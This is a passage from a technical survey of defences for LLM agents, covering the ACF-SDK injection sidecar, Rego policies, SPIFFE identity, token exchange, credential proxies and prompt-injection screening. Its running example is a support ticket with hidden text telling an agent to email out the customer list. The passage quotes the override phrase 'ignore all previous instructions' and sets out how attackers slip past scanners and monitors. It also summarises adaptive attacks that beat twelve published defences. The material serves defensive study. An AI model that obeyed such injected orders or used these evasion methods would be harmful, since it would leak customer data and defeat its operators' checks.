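The nonce prevents replay. An attacker who copies a whole message also copies its valid signature, so the sidecar stores each nonce for five minutes and rejects any message that repeats one. The header has no timestamp, so an old message would apparently be accepted again after that. At present the attacker would gain little, because the sidecar would only issue another verdict on the same text. Replay will matter more if a later version keeps a running score for each session, because repeated messages could distort that score.

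The sidecar replies with one byte for ALLOW, SANITISE or BLOCK, followed by a length field and, for SANITISE, a cleaned version of the text. The reply is unsigned, so the library relies on the operating system to ensure that the program at the other end of the socket is the sidecar.

### From text to score

*Phase 2*, the project's document on its processing pipeline, describes four stages. The first, validation, checks that the JSON object names one of the four hooks, states a provenance and contains something to examine. If any of these is missing, the sidecar returns BLOCK and, in its default "strict" mode, skips the remaining stages. Developers can turn strict mode off to run every stage and collect all the warnings.

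The second stage, normalisation, undoes common ways of disguising text. It decodes URL codes, such as "%20" for a space, and repeats this until nothing changes, because attackers sometimes encode text twice. It does the same for Base64, a way of writing any data in letters, digits and a few symbols. Next it applies NFKC, a Unicode standard that converts variants such as full-width letters to their ordinary forms, and deletes seven kinds of invisible character. Finally, it changes digits and symbols used as letters back to the letters, such as 3 to "e" and @ to "a".

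The result is a separate copy for scanning. The original text stays unchanged because the last step also alters ordinary numbers, turning "4012" into "aol2". That step can also substitute the wrong letter. It converts "!gnore" to "ignore", but it always changes 1 to "l", so "1gnore" becomes "lgnore" and doesn't match a phrase that starts with "ignore".

In the third stage, the sidecar scans the copy for known attack phrases with the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which can look for thousands of phrases in a single pass. A match produces a signal (a named warning) called "jailbreak_pattern". For a tool call, the scan also looks up the tool's name in a list of permitted tools. For memory, it looks up the key, the name under which the agent files the note.

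Two of the defaults are risky. An empty list permits every tool or key, and if the file of attack phrases is missing, the sidecar logs a warning and continues with no phrases. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires the opposite in both cases.

The fourth stage turns the signals into a score from 0 to 1. Each signal *s* has a weight *w*(*s*), and each provenance *p* has a multiplier *t*(*p*):

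score = *t*(*p*) × max *w*(*s*)

The sidecar uses the highest weight rather than the sum, so that ten weak signals can't outrank one strong one. This choice may not be final. In *Pr b python api*, contributor shayankashif123 proposes an extra filter that works the same way and asks reviewers whether a weighted sum would be better. In the sample configuration, a score of 0.85 or more means BLOCK, from 0.50 up to 0.85 means SANITISE, and anything lower means ALLOW.

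### Ticket 4012 with the project's numbers

A known attack phrase, such as the project's sample "ignore all previous instructions", has a weight of 0.9, and a forbidden memory key has a weight of 0.7. The sample configuration multiplies the weight by 1.0 for text from a user, 0.8 for tool output, 0.7 for retrieved text and 0.6 for memory. Suppose the shop adopts these settings and permits the search, refund and email tools, but hasn't put "finance_contact" on its list of memory keys.

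| What the hook sends | Provenance | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 4012 as the attacker wrote it | Retrieved | 0 | ALLOW |
| The same ticket with the sample phrase added | Retrieved | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | SANITISE |
| The ticket with the phrase, pasted into the chat by the employee | User | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 | BLOCK |
| A call to email the customer list to the outside address | Any | 0 | ALLOW |
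| A note saved under the forbidden key | Memory | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | ALLOW |

The original ticket passes because its order to email the customer list contains no stock attack phrase. Adding such a phrase raises the score to 0.63, but the cleaning may not remove the danger. In the architecture document's example, the sidecar removes the matched phrase and puts a warning at the front. The order to email the customer list didn't match anything, so it would stay in the ticket. The Phase 2 sidecar returned no cleaned text, and the developers left that to Phase 3.

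The email call passes because the scan checks the tool's name but not the recipient. The forbidden note passes because the discount for memory lowers its score below 0.50. Even at full weight, the note would score only 0.70, so the list of memory keys can never block anything by score alone.

No signal has a weight above 1.0, so retrieved text can score at most 0.7 and tool output at most 0.8. Under these settings, the score can block a user's text but never a stranger's ticket. The developers give user text full weight because they consider direct injection the highest risk. That may suit a public chatbot, but in the shop the employee is the most trustworthy source and the ticket is the least trustworthy.

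There is a practical reason to respond differently to attack phrases in retrieved text. The shop's documents might include a security manual that quotes such phrases, and blocking the manual would stop the employee's task, while cleaning it would let the task continue. The configuration instead treats a retrieved phrase as less dangerous, which this reason doesn't justify.

### Thresholds and rules

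If the shop lowered the blocking threshold to 0.60, the sidecar would block both the security manual and the ticket that contains the stock phrase. It would still allow the original ticket and the email call, because both score zero, which is below any useful threshold.

ACF-SDK's score measures how closely the text resembles known attacks. It is as predictable as any rule, since the same text always produces the same score. A rule about the action instead restricts which emails the agent may send, regardless of the text. Policy as code means writing such rules in a formal language and testing and versioning them like other software.

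ACF-SDK uses Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source rule engine, and OPA's language, Rego. CNCF's *OPA security self-assessment*, from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, describes how a program asks OPA whenever it needs an authorisation decision. OPA doesn't authenticate anyone, so the program has to establish who is asking. Rules in separate files are easier to review, and developers can test them without running the agent, as AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* points out. A short Rego rule for the shop might be:

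```rego
package shop.tools

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "send_email"
    input.args.to == input.ticket.customer_email
}
```

The "default" line makes the engine refuse every call that no rule permits. The block below it permits an email only if both conditions hold, so the engine refuses the email that would send the customer list to the outside address. If the ticket's record is missing, the second condition can't hold and the engine refuses the email. A real policy would need similar rules for the shop's other tools.

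The rule needs the customer's real address, which has to come from the shop's database because an attacker could write any address in the ticket. The rule also doesn't check the content of the email, so if the attacker is the customer and asks the agent to include the customer list in its reply, the rule allows it. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which writes its rules in another logic language, notes that a deterministic rule can still be wrong. It recommends measuring how many of the rules the test cases exercise, and testing with scenarios from people who didn't write the rules.

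Rules can also conflict. In ABI-Core's *Policy Development*, a guide for another agent project, one sample rule lets a finance agent make any trade and another denies trades of 50,000 or more. For a trade of 60,000, the engine returns both "allow" and "deny", and the program that requested the decision has to give the denial priority. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, has a built-in rule that a matching "forbid" always overrides a "permit".

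Writing rules by hand for every policy takes a lot of work. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses language models to translate prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar. The models draft and criticise the rules in advance, and a conventional engine applies them while the agent works.

The alternative is to have a model check each action as it happens, which takes more time and computation. *NOMOS* (2026) includes a reconstruction of PolicyGuard, a system of this kind. In 250 simulated airline conversations, the reconstruction made 347 extra model calls and increased the average running time by 74%. A fixed rule took microseconds and needed no model calls. But a rule can test only facts that the program supplies in a structured form. For example, it is hard to write a Rego rule that tests whether a reply is misleading.

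It isn't clear how much the verdicts of C2SI's *ACF-SDK* depend on its Rego rules. According to its README as of 1 May 2026, Phase 3 is complete and the rule engine is running. But according to a security assessment linked from the README, live decisions depend mainly on the score thresholds, and the assessment's first recommendation is to connect the rule engine fully.

The assessment may be older, because the project was changing quickly. On 1 April, *Feat/http api mvp* (shayankashif123, 2026) described a sidecar that still returned ALLOW for everything. An operator can settle the question by adding a rule that forbids a harmless call with a score of zero and then making that call. If the sidecar returns ALLOW, the rules don't govern its decisions.

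### Attacks spread over several turns

The first version of ACF-SDK is stateless, meaning that the sidecar checks each message without any record of earlier ones. The message format has a field for history, but it is always empty.

An attacker can get past a stateless check by splitting an attack across several requests. Suppose a stranger sends the shop three tickets. The first asks the agent to note an address for the finance team, the second asks which customers bought the same kettle, and the third asks it to forward that answer to finance. Each request might pass on its own, and the check can't connect them. *DeepContext* (2026) identifies the same gap in current guard models, which can't link a harmless-looking opening to an attack several turns later.

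Keeping the earlier scores helps only if the sidecar combines them properly. A natural choice is a weighted average that gives recent turns more influence. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, shows why this fails. If turn *i* has score *s*ᵢ and a positive weight *w*ᵢ, then

average = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ ≤ max *s*ᵢ

The average can never exceed the highest single score. Four suspicious turns that each score 0.5 average 0.5, and so do forty. With a threshold of 0.7, an attacker who stays at 0.5 can continue indefinitely.

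Corll's formula starts from the highest score and adds to it:

score = max *s*ᵢ + 0.45 × (share of turns with a match) + bonuses

The result can't exceed 1. The bonuses cover additional kinds of suspicious phrases, scores that keep rising, and near-identical messages. Four turns at 0.5 now score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, well above the threshold.

In a test, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from a collection of hostile phrases, because no public set of multi-turn injection attacks existed. Attacks were also far more common in the test than they would be in most organizations. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 93% of alarms would be false if one conversation in a thousand were an attack.

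An attacker who knows the formula can also lower the score by adding harmless messages. Four messages at 0.5 among six harmless ones give 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.68, just below the threshold, if none triggers a bonus. Corll's scanner, like ACF-SDK's, looks for set phrases, and it detected none of the attacks in two other collections that used innocent language. It would probably miss the three tickets for the same reason.

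A model that reads the whole conversation can follow its meaning. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) puts such a model between a user and a chatbot to stop the user from extracting harmful content. The model checks separately for a harmful goal, a false claim of authority, gradual escalation and a harmful answer. Each check gives a verdict rather than a score, and any one of them can block the turn, even if the others pass.

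In a test of 50 attacks that split a harmful request into innocent questions, the firewall let through 2%, compared with 30% with no defence and 20% and 24% for two defences that reduced the conversation to a single score. On 50 attacks written by people, the firewall let through 14%, compared with 74% with no defence and 40% to 50% for the two scoring defences. The firewall also refused 8% of harmless prompts.

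Guida and colleagues built the two scoring systems from published descriptions, so the originals might do better. They also wrote the firewall's instructions using some of the test conversations, although it did about as well on separate ones. One small model makes all four checks, and it has to read the attacker's text. This is the more serious problem for an agent because a successful injection could change all four verdicts at once, and they didn't test for that.

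Rules can also depend on what the agent has already done. For example, a rule might forbid emails to outside addresses once the agent has fetched the customer list. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) cites Dogwood, an experimental language that adds conditions about past events to rules derived from Cedar.

A stateless engine can still apply such a rule if the caller sends the history with each request. In Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, the program that hosts the agent provides all the context. The engine then has to trust the history it receives, and a compromised agent that writes its own history can leave out the customer list.

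ACF-SDK's planned second version would instead keep the history in the sidecar. For each session, it would store an earlier score, a count of turns, an expiry time and the rate at which old evidence loses weight. The developers haven't specified how they will combine the old score with the new one. If they average them, the result will have the flaw Corll identified.

The sidecar also has to identify which messages belong together. MCP used to provide a session identifier, but the protocol's July release removed it, according to *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026). A sidecar that links tool calls now needs its own identifier.

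Checking session history still misses an attack that stays in memory until another session. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) reports that four open-source guard models detected between 0% and 14.8% of such attacks when the attacker planted the text, and between 0.4% and 36.2% when the text resurfaced in a later session. The false finance contact in the shop's notes is an attack of this kind.

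### Maturity and the ATLAS assessment

ACF-SDK is an early design with working code, and C2SI had published no releases as of 1 May. The developers had written unit tests, including 49 for the Go program by the end of Phase 2, but still listed the integration tests, with 33 attack messages, as unfinished. Unit tests can confirm that a known phrase produces the right signal, but not how many real attacks the sidecar stops. The project's documents give no detection or false alarm rates.

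The README gives the sidecar's delay as 4 to 8 milliseconds, with a worst case of about 10. These figures come from a design budget, not from measurements. The budget allots 1 to 2 milliseconds to normalisation, 1 to 3 to scanning and 1 to 2 to scoring and rules, with the rest for sending and checking the message. It includes no time for the language model that the developers also plan to use to examine text with a middling score. Corll estimates that a model used as a classifier adds 100 to 500 milliseconds per request.

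The developers have compared the project with MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics that attackers use against AI systems. ACF-SDK's ratings for its coverage are:

| Coverage | ATLAS categories |
|---|---|
| Strong | AI attack staging, execution, defence evasion (text only) |
| Partial to strong | Exfiltration |
| Partial | Initial access, AI model access, discovery, persistence, privilege escalation, credential access, collection, impact |
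| Low | Reconnaissance |
| None | Resource development |

"Defence evasion" here mostly means disguised text, which the normalisation stage addresses. "Execution" means harmful actions through tools, and "resource development" means preparations the attacker makes elsewhere, which no sidecar could prevent. In a second list, arranged by technique, the developers rate the project strong against direct injection, indirect injection and tool abuse, and partial to strong against memory poisoning. They rate it weak against attacks through images and other non-text input, theft of the model, poisoned training data and compromised suppliers.

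The weak ratings are convincing because those attacks mostly happen outside the agent's working session. Some of the strong ratings are harder to accept. The developers say the rating for tool abuse holds only if every call goes through the hook, but the call to email the customer list does go through it and still scores zero. For indirect injection, the sample settings can't block a ticket based on its score. The ratings describe what the full design might achieve if the rule engine were connected and had good rules.

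The developers acknowledge that new attacks may not resemble any known phrase and that the scanner may miss rewordings in other languages. The improvements they list include a hook for tool results, stronger checks on where memories came from, and rules about where a tool may send data. The shop would need all three to deal properly with ticket 4012.

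## Identity and credentials

Rules about refunds and emails depend on who made the request, and neither OPA nor the signature on an ACF-SDK message establishes the requester's identity. Before the shop's payment service pays out £30, it needs to verify which program sent the request and on which employee's behalf.

### Which program is calling

The simplest way for an agent to prove its identity is with an API key in its configuration, but anyone who copies the key can pose as the agent until the key is replaced. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, instead uses a short-lived identity document, usually an X.509 certificate of the kind that websites use. The document names a workload (a piece of software deployed for one purpose) with an identifier such as spiffe://shop.example/support-agent. The workload uses the certificate and a matching private key to prove that the name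 is its own.

A program that needed a secret to obtain its first certificate would still have a secret to protect. SPIRE, which implements the SPIFFE standard, avoids this by examining the program from outside. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a helper program that runs on every machine. SPIRE first verifies the machine. When a program on that machine requests an identity, the helper queries the operating system about the process and supplies a certificate and key if the details match what the operator registered. The helper replaces both frequently, so a stolen key soon stops working.

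The certificates allow mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the encryption used on the web, only the server has to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, the support agent and the payment service each present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key, without sending the key. Each checks the other's certificate against a set of trusted root certificates. The payment service can therefore identify the calling program before it reads the request. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, reports that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE in production alongside related standards.

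A sidecar complicates certificate-based authentication because a certificate covers only one connection. If the sidecar decrypts the agent's traffic and opens a second connection, the destination service receives the sidecar's certificate rather than the agent's. SPIFFE also offers signed tokens that a proxy can pass along, but recommends certificates where possible because anyone who intercepts a token can reuse it.

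SPIFFE also assumes that one workload can't steal another's credentials, but operators have to ensure this, which is harder inside a pod. If the shop registers the sidecar by its user ID, an agent that manages to run under the same ID could obtain the sidecar's certificate. Kubernetes has its own workload identity, the service account, which it assigns to the whole pod. By default, it puts the account's token in every container. Podala Narasimha gives each agent a separate service account and disables the automatic token in pods that don't call the Kubernetes API.

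### The confused deputy

Suppose a trainee at the shop is allowed to read tickets but not issue refunds, while the agent is allowed to refund anyone because senior staff use it for that. If the trainee asks the agent to refund a friend's order, the agent calls the payment service with a valid certificate and the service pays the refund, without anyone forging a credential or injecting any text.

This is the confused-deputy attack in its original form. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example, in which a compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory. A user without access to that directory told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file there, and the compiler overwrote the file using its own permission. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a definition for agents. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs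 of requester and resource, the attack occurs when the agent uses a resource for which

(user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*

The payment service can't check the first condition unless the request identifies the user, and according to Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026), it often doesn't. Many agents log in with a fixed name and secret and receive a token that doesn't identify the user, or they share an API key with broad access. Others forward the employee's login token, which identifies the user but may give access to far more services than the task requires.

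Token exchange addresses both problems. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, the internet standard for it, distinguish impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, a service can't tell the agent from the employee. Under delegation, the token identifies both. In the shop, the sidecar or a gateway would send the identity provider two tokens, one for the employee and one for the agent, and request a third that works only at the payment service and only for refunds. The provider checks that this agent may act for this employee, then issues a token with contents like these:

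```json
{
  "sub": "employee@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/support-agent" },
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "exp": 1796461260
}
```

The token's "sub" field identifies the employee, and "act" identifies the agent acting for them. Other fields give the service that should accept the token, the permitted operation and the expiry time. If a trainee who is not allowed to issue refunds asks the agent for one, the identity provider can refuse to issue a token for refunds, or the payment service can look up the trainee's rights and refuse to pay.

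The standard defines the format and leaves these decisions to the organisation, so a payment service that checks only the agent's entry would still pay the trainee's friend. Jones and colleagues also warn that a token requested for several services and several operations permits every one of those operations at every one of those services. The shop should therefore request a separate token for each service. Tokens should also expire quickly (the standard's example lasts a minute), because cancelling the employee's original token doesn't necessarily cancel one derived from it.

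Conventions for agents are still taking shape. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that there is no consistent way to describe delegation relationships across different kinds of token. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) proposes reusing existing identity standards for agents instead of inventing new ones. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force has adopted this draft, which was written by employees of companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta.

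The table compares the two kinds of credential, assuming that the payment service checks the rights of everyone the token identifies.

| Situation | Agent's own credential | Token identifying employee and agent |
|---|---|---|
| The trainee asks for a refund | Service pays | Service refuses |
| A senior employee asks for a refund | Service pays | Service pays |
| A senior employee asks the agent to work through the tickets, and hidden text in one causes a refund to a stranger | Service pays | Service pays |

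In the last case, every field of the token is correct. The stranger caused the refund but never logged in, so the token identifies the employee. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces a similar attack from a message in an inbox of invoices to an unauthorised payment. The final service can authenticate the caller but can't determine that text in the message led to the request. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this kind of failure as an authorised agent being used in a way that was not intended.

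### The credential proxy

Many outside services still require an API key, and a key that reaches the agent tends to spread. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, list conversation history, logs, stored memory, generated code and error messages among the places where copies accumulate. A credential proxy keeps the key in the sidecar. In the shop, a refund would go through these steps:

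1. The agent sends the order number and amount, without a key, to the sidecar at a local address inside the pod.
2. The sidecar checks that the destination is on its list and that the request is within its size and rate limits.
3. It reads the payment key from a file that only its own container can open, and adds the key to the request.
4. It forwards the request to the payment service over an encrypted connection.
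5. It returns the service's reply to the agent.

The agent addresses the sidecar directly, so the sidecar can read the request without presenting a substitute certificate for the payment service. Code that takes over the agent can't print the key, save it in the agent's notes or email it to anyone. An attacker who stole the key could make requests from another machine long after the session ended, but one who controls only the agent has to keep working through it, where the sidecar's limits apply and the shop can stop the pod.

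Kenney and colleagues tested a proxy of this kind sold by their employer, Corvic. In September 2026 they ran code in the product's sandbox and searched for the key, and all 16 of their checks passed. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code had supplied no key. They found no key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 common file locations. They also found none in the responses from three websites that echo back whatever they receive. Two cloud metadata addresses, from which programs can often obtain cloud credentials, didn't respond.

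One connection, to an economic data service, kept the key secret but failed because the proxy put the key in a header and the service required it in the URL. The tests did not cover redirects or a compromised service at an approved address. A compromised service would receive the key with every request and could return it to the agent in an error message unless the sidecar removed it.

A hijacked agent can still use the proxy for anything the proxy permits. If hidden text in a ticket causes the agent to request a refund to a stranger, the proxy adds the real key and the payment service accepts the request. In Kenney and colleagues' own risk scores, which are judgements rather than measurements, the proxy lowers the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowers the score for a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

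A shared key also makes the trainee's attack possible again, because the payment service receives the same key whoever makes the request. If the service accepts exchanged tokens, the sidecar can add one instead of the key. The sidecar then has to get the employee's identity from a source the agent can't change, because if the agent writes the name in each request, a hijacked agent can write the manager's name.

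### Nine agents at a healthcare company

In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti (2026) describes a credential proxy as one of four layers of protection for nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. Maiti does not name the company, but writes of "our production fleet" and is vice-president of trust at Commure, a healthcare technology company. The paper is therefore an executive's account of the company's own systems. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and ran on virtual machines in Google's cloud.

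On 11 March 2026, an agent built to audit the others scanned all nine machines and reported four high-severity findings:

- One machine had 12 keys in its .bashrc, a file of commands that runs when a user opens a shell. They included a GitHub access token and credentials for Amazon Bedrock, the service that supplied the model.
- On the same machine, any user could read the configuration file that held the agent's credentials.
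- A second machine had the same fault in its configuration file.
- A third had a Bedrock key in its .bashrc.

The other six machines had no findings above low severity. Automated procedures removed the keys from the shell files and tightened the file permissions the same day. Maiti doesn't report replacing the keys, although any process on the affected machines could have copied them. The procedures also saved backups of the shell files, which may still contain the keys. Medium-severity findings about tokens in other files remained open.

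The proxy played no part in these repairs because the company hadn't yet moved its agents to the system that would include it. The paper's abstract presents all four layers as implemented, but its later account of the machines shows a different position:

| Layer | Purpose | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor sandbox | Separate the agent from the host's kernel | Planned for the move to Kubernetes |
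| Credential proxy sidecar | Keep keys out of the agent's container | Planned for the move to Kubernetes |
| List of permitted destinations for each agent | Block other outbound traffic | Planned; the latest machines had DNS filtering and logged outbound traffic |
| Prompt integrity framework | Label untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Five prompt rules in use on all nine agents; the full framework belonged to the target design |

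Maiti gives figures for the delay gVisor adds, so the company may have tried gVisor separately. The paper also describes a 90-day deployment, but its dated events span 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March.

The study provides good evidence that keys get stored carelessly on working systems and that a scan can find them, but it doesn't measure whether the proxy or the other planned layers reduce successful attacks. It had no control group, and Maiti reports no attacks on the fleet before or after the changes. Maiti also claims in the abstract to cover all eleven patterns from an earlier red-team study, in which researchers attacked agents to find their weaknesses. This claim is based on matching each pattern to a defence on paper, and the paper's table lists defences for only nine, one of them partial.

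The target design also lets the audit agent contact Google's metadata address, where it may be able to obtain cloud credentials without going through the proxy. The agent has remote access to all nine machines, and Maiti acknowledges that this makes it the fleet's most valuable target.

### Agyn's tool containers

In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe their company's open-source platform, which keeps each key with the tool that uses it. Every pod has one container for the agent and others for its MCP servers. In the shop, the payment server's container would hold the payment key and offer a tool for issuing refunds, while the agent's container would hold no key for the payment service.

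Keeping each key in its own tool server restricts the agent more than a general credential proxy does. If Maiti's proxy permitted the payment service by its address alone, it would add the key to any request the agent sent there, including one to change the bank account that receives the shop's income. A payment tool server offers only the functions its developers included. A compromised tool server also exposes only its own key, whereas Maiti's sidecar holds every key its agent uses. But the shop has to trust each tool server with a real key, and an outside company may have written the server.

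The containers have separate files and processes but share the pod's internal network. A compromised tool server couldn't read the other servers' keys, but it could probably send them requests unless each server checked who was calling.

Agyn also creates a certificate for each agent when it starts and deletes the agent's network identity when it stops, normally after five idle minutes. Each running agent works for one user on one task. A service could therefore look up the employee from the agent's certificate, so a hijacked agent couldn't simply claim to work for the manager. Benkovich and Valkov compare Agyn's features with those of four other platforms but report no attack tests.

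### Valid credentials on harmful requests

Scientific computing clusters have the same problem on a larger scale. An agent there may run with a researcher's full access to several projects and read shared files in which someone else has hidden instructions. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) call an agent that follows such instructions a "hijacked authorized agent" in *Attestation is All You Need*. The agent still passes login and permission checks, so their system, AEGIS, checks its behaviour instead.

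Each job has a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use and sets how much data it may send. An eBPF monitor records what the agent's processes do. Every second, a collector signs the record and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile and can slow, suspend or stop the job. The verifier also compares agents with one another to detect when one leaves data in a shared file for another to send out.

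On a real machine, AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each. Detection took about half a second because the researchers launched each attack halfway through a one-second reporting period. By then, these small test attacks had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, but a real attack could easily send out a customer list in that time. In a separate simulation, the best of the simpler defences detected two of the four attacks, and AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions. Li and colleagues designed the attacks themselves and did not test an attacker who knew the profile and stayed within it.

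If the kernel and collector are intact, the signed record proves what the agent's processes did, but not that the profile was strict enough. The shop's profile would have to allow access to both the customer database and the mail server, so emailing the customer list might not violate it. A limit on data volume might stop a large list, but only after some of it had been sent.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, instead sign each operation. Every agent and tool has its own key, and the caller computes

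signature = Sign(*K*, arguments ‖ policy)

where *K* is the caller's key and "policy" identifies the rules that apply. A check at the receiving tool, either inside its process or in a sidecar, verifies the signature and then evaluates the rules. This prevents anyone from changing an email's recipient on the way or substituting a looser policy. It is also more specific than a certificate or an exchanged token, which, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out, isn't tied to an individual tool call. If one agent delegates work to another, the second receives only permissions that both hold.

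Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system blocked every attack in 174 test cases with no false alarms. They wrote the tests themselves, and the 174 cases are 18 attack variants repeated across different agent frameworks and settings. By their own classification, cryptography alone stops only one of the eleven attack patterns they tested, session tampering, although they argue that an attacker would have to break the cryptography. Stopping the other ten, including prompt injection and the confused deputy, depends on the rules.

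In one worked example, hidden text in a financial document causes the model to request a file called credentials.db. The agent's signature is valid, but a rule against any path containing "credential" blocks the request. The same rule wouldn't block a request for customers.csv. If an organisation has written no policy at some level, that level adds no restriction, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults.

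In the shop, the agent would sign the email that sends the customer list to the attacker's address, just as it signs every other email. The token would correctly identify the employee who asked the agent to work through the tickets. The mail tool would verify the signature and the token and send the list, unless the shop also had a rule about who may receive it.

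## Screening text for prompt injection

The instruction to send the customer list is in the text of ticket 4012, which the sidecar can examine before the model reads it. The sidecar can then withhold the ticket, delete part of it, label it, or pass it on unchanged.

How hard an injection is to detect depends on its wording. The plain version of the ticket gives the agent a direct order in white text on a white background. A more careful attacker could present the same request as shop procedure by adding a sentence to the customer's remarks about the kettle, saying that finance receives a copy of the customer records at a given address whenever a refund closes. This version contains no order, stock attack phrase or hidden text.

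### Ways to screen a ticket

ACF-SDK's scan uses pattern matching, which looks for known attack phrases and misses even the plain version of the ticket. The shop could add a pattern such as "customer list" followed by an email address, but this would miss the reworded ticket, which says "customer records". Pattern matching is fast and predictable, and it works best against attackers who reuse each other's wording.

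A pattern can also describe formatting. The sidecar can compare a ticket's source with what a person would see and remove any invisible text. This removes the hidden order from the plain ticket, however the attacker phrases it. It doesn't stop the reworded ticket, because that attacker doesn't need to hide the text. The employee who asked the agent to work through the morning's tickets may never open this one.

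A trained classifier is a small language model trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. It scores each new text, and the operator sets the score at which the sidecar intervenes. A classifier can recognise variations on the attacks it was trained on, so it would probably flag the plain order, but the reworded sentence looks like many genuine office messages. A classifier that reads only the ticket also has no information about what the shop's finance team really receives.

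A detector can score well on standard benchmarks and still miss many attacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which Attention Tracker, a detector with a perfect score on standard benchmarks, missed 69% of another set of attacks. When the attackers changed only the separator characters in their texts, it missed all of them.

The sidecar can instead ask a second, general-purpose model to judge the ticket. If this judge also receives the employee's request and the shop's rules, it has the best chance of catching the reworded version, since refunding a kettle doesn't require sending out customer records. An injection can mislead the judge too, but getting past two models is harder for an attacker than getting past one. If both models come from the same family, though, one text may well fool both.

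Labelling leaves the text in place and marks where it came from. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov et al., 2025) proposes wrapping every user message and tool result in tags that identify its type. It adds hashes so that software can detect alterations, and standing instructions that tell the model to disregard unsafe content. The scheme is weaker than HTTPS, to which the paper compares it, because a browser refuses a connection when the certificate check fails, whereas a model can ignore a tag. An attacker can also type a closing tag into the ticket, so that the text after it appears to come from the shop. The sidecar therefore has to strip such tags from incoming text or use tags that nobody can guess. Taint marks don't rely on the model to obey them, because software outside the model enforces them.

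Finally, the sidecar can delete the suspect passage and let the rest of the ticket through, so that the customer still gets a reply. Deletion requires another method to find the passage, as well as its exact start and end. If the sidecar removes the instruction but leaves the sentence about the finance contact, the agent may still save the attacker's address. Deleting a phrase can also join the words on either side into a new one. An attacker can exploit this by placing one forbidden phrase inside another, so the sidecar has to scan again after every deletion.

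### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers usually test a defence on a published collection of attacks written before the defence existed, but a real attacker can study the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much this matters by designing attacks against each of twelve published defences. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

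Each automated attack ran a loop that proposed candidate texts, scored how close each came to the attacker's goal, and used the best to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the most successful candidates. In another, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to write better attacks. A third used gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the target model's output, but the researchers found this method less reliable. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

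For each defence, the team chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They allowed themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how efficiently. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, since automatic graders can be fooled too.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and added prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
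| Further training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden tests | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents that use tools, fixed attacks succeeded against these defenses as little as 1% of the time. Once the attacker adapted, neither defense measurably changed which kinds of attack worked. Attackers often described the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's own task, so repeating the request did not help.

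Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters with a program that received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. The texts that got through often resembled routine workplace notes, like the reworded ticket, and the researchers concluded that the filters couldn't have caught them without flagging much more harmless text. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

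MELON and Data Sentinel, two of the twelve defences, use hidden tests. MELON runs the agent a second time on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a request to summarise them. If the shop's agent tries to email the customer list even when its only job is to summarise ticket 4012, the instruction must have come from the ticket. Without any information about how MELON worked, the search program reached 76% success against it, by chance finding texts that took effect only in the ordinary run. When given the full design, it reached 95%. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the untrusted text, and treats a failure to repeat the word as a sign of injection. The researchers found texts that passed this test and still changed the model's task.

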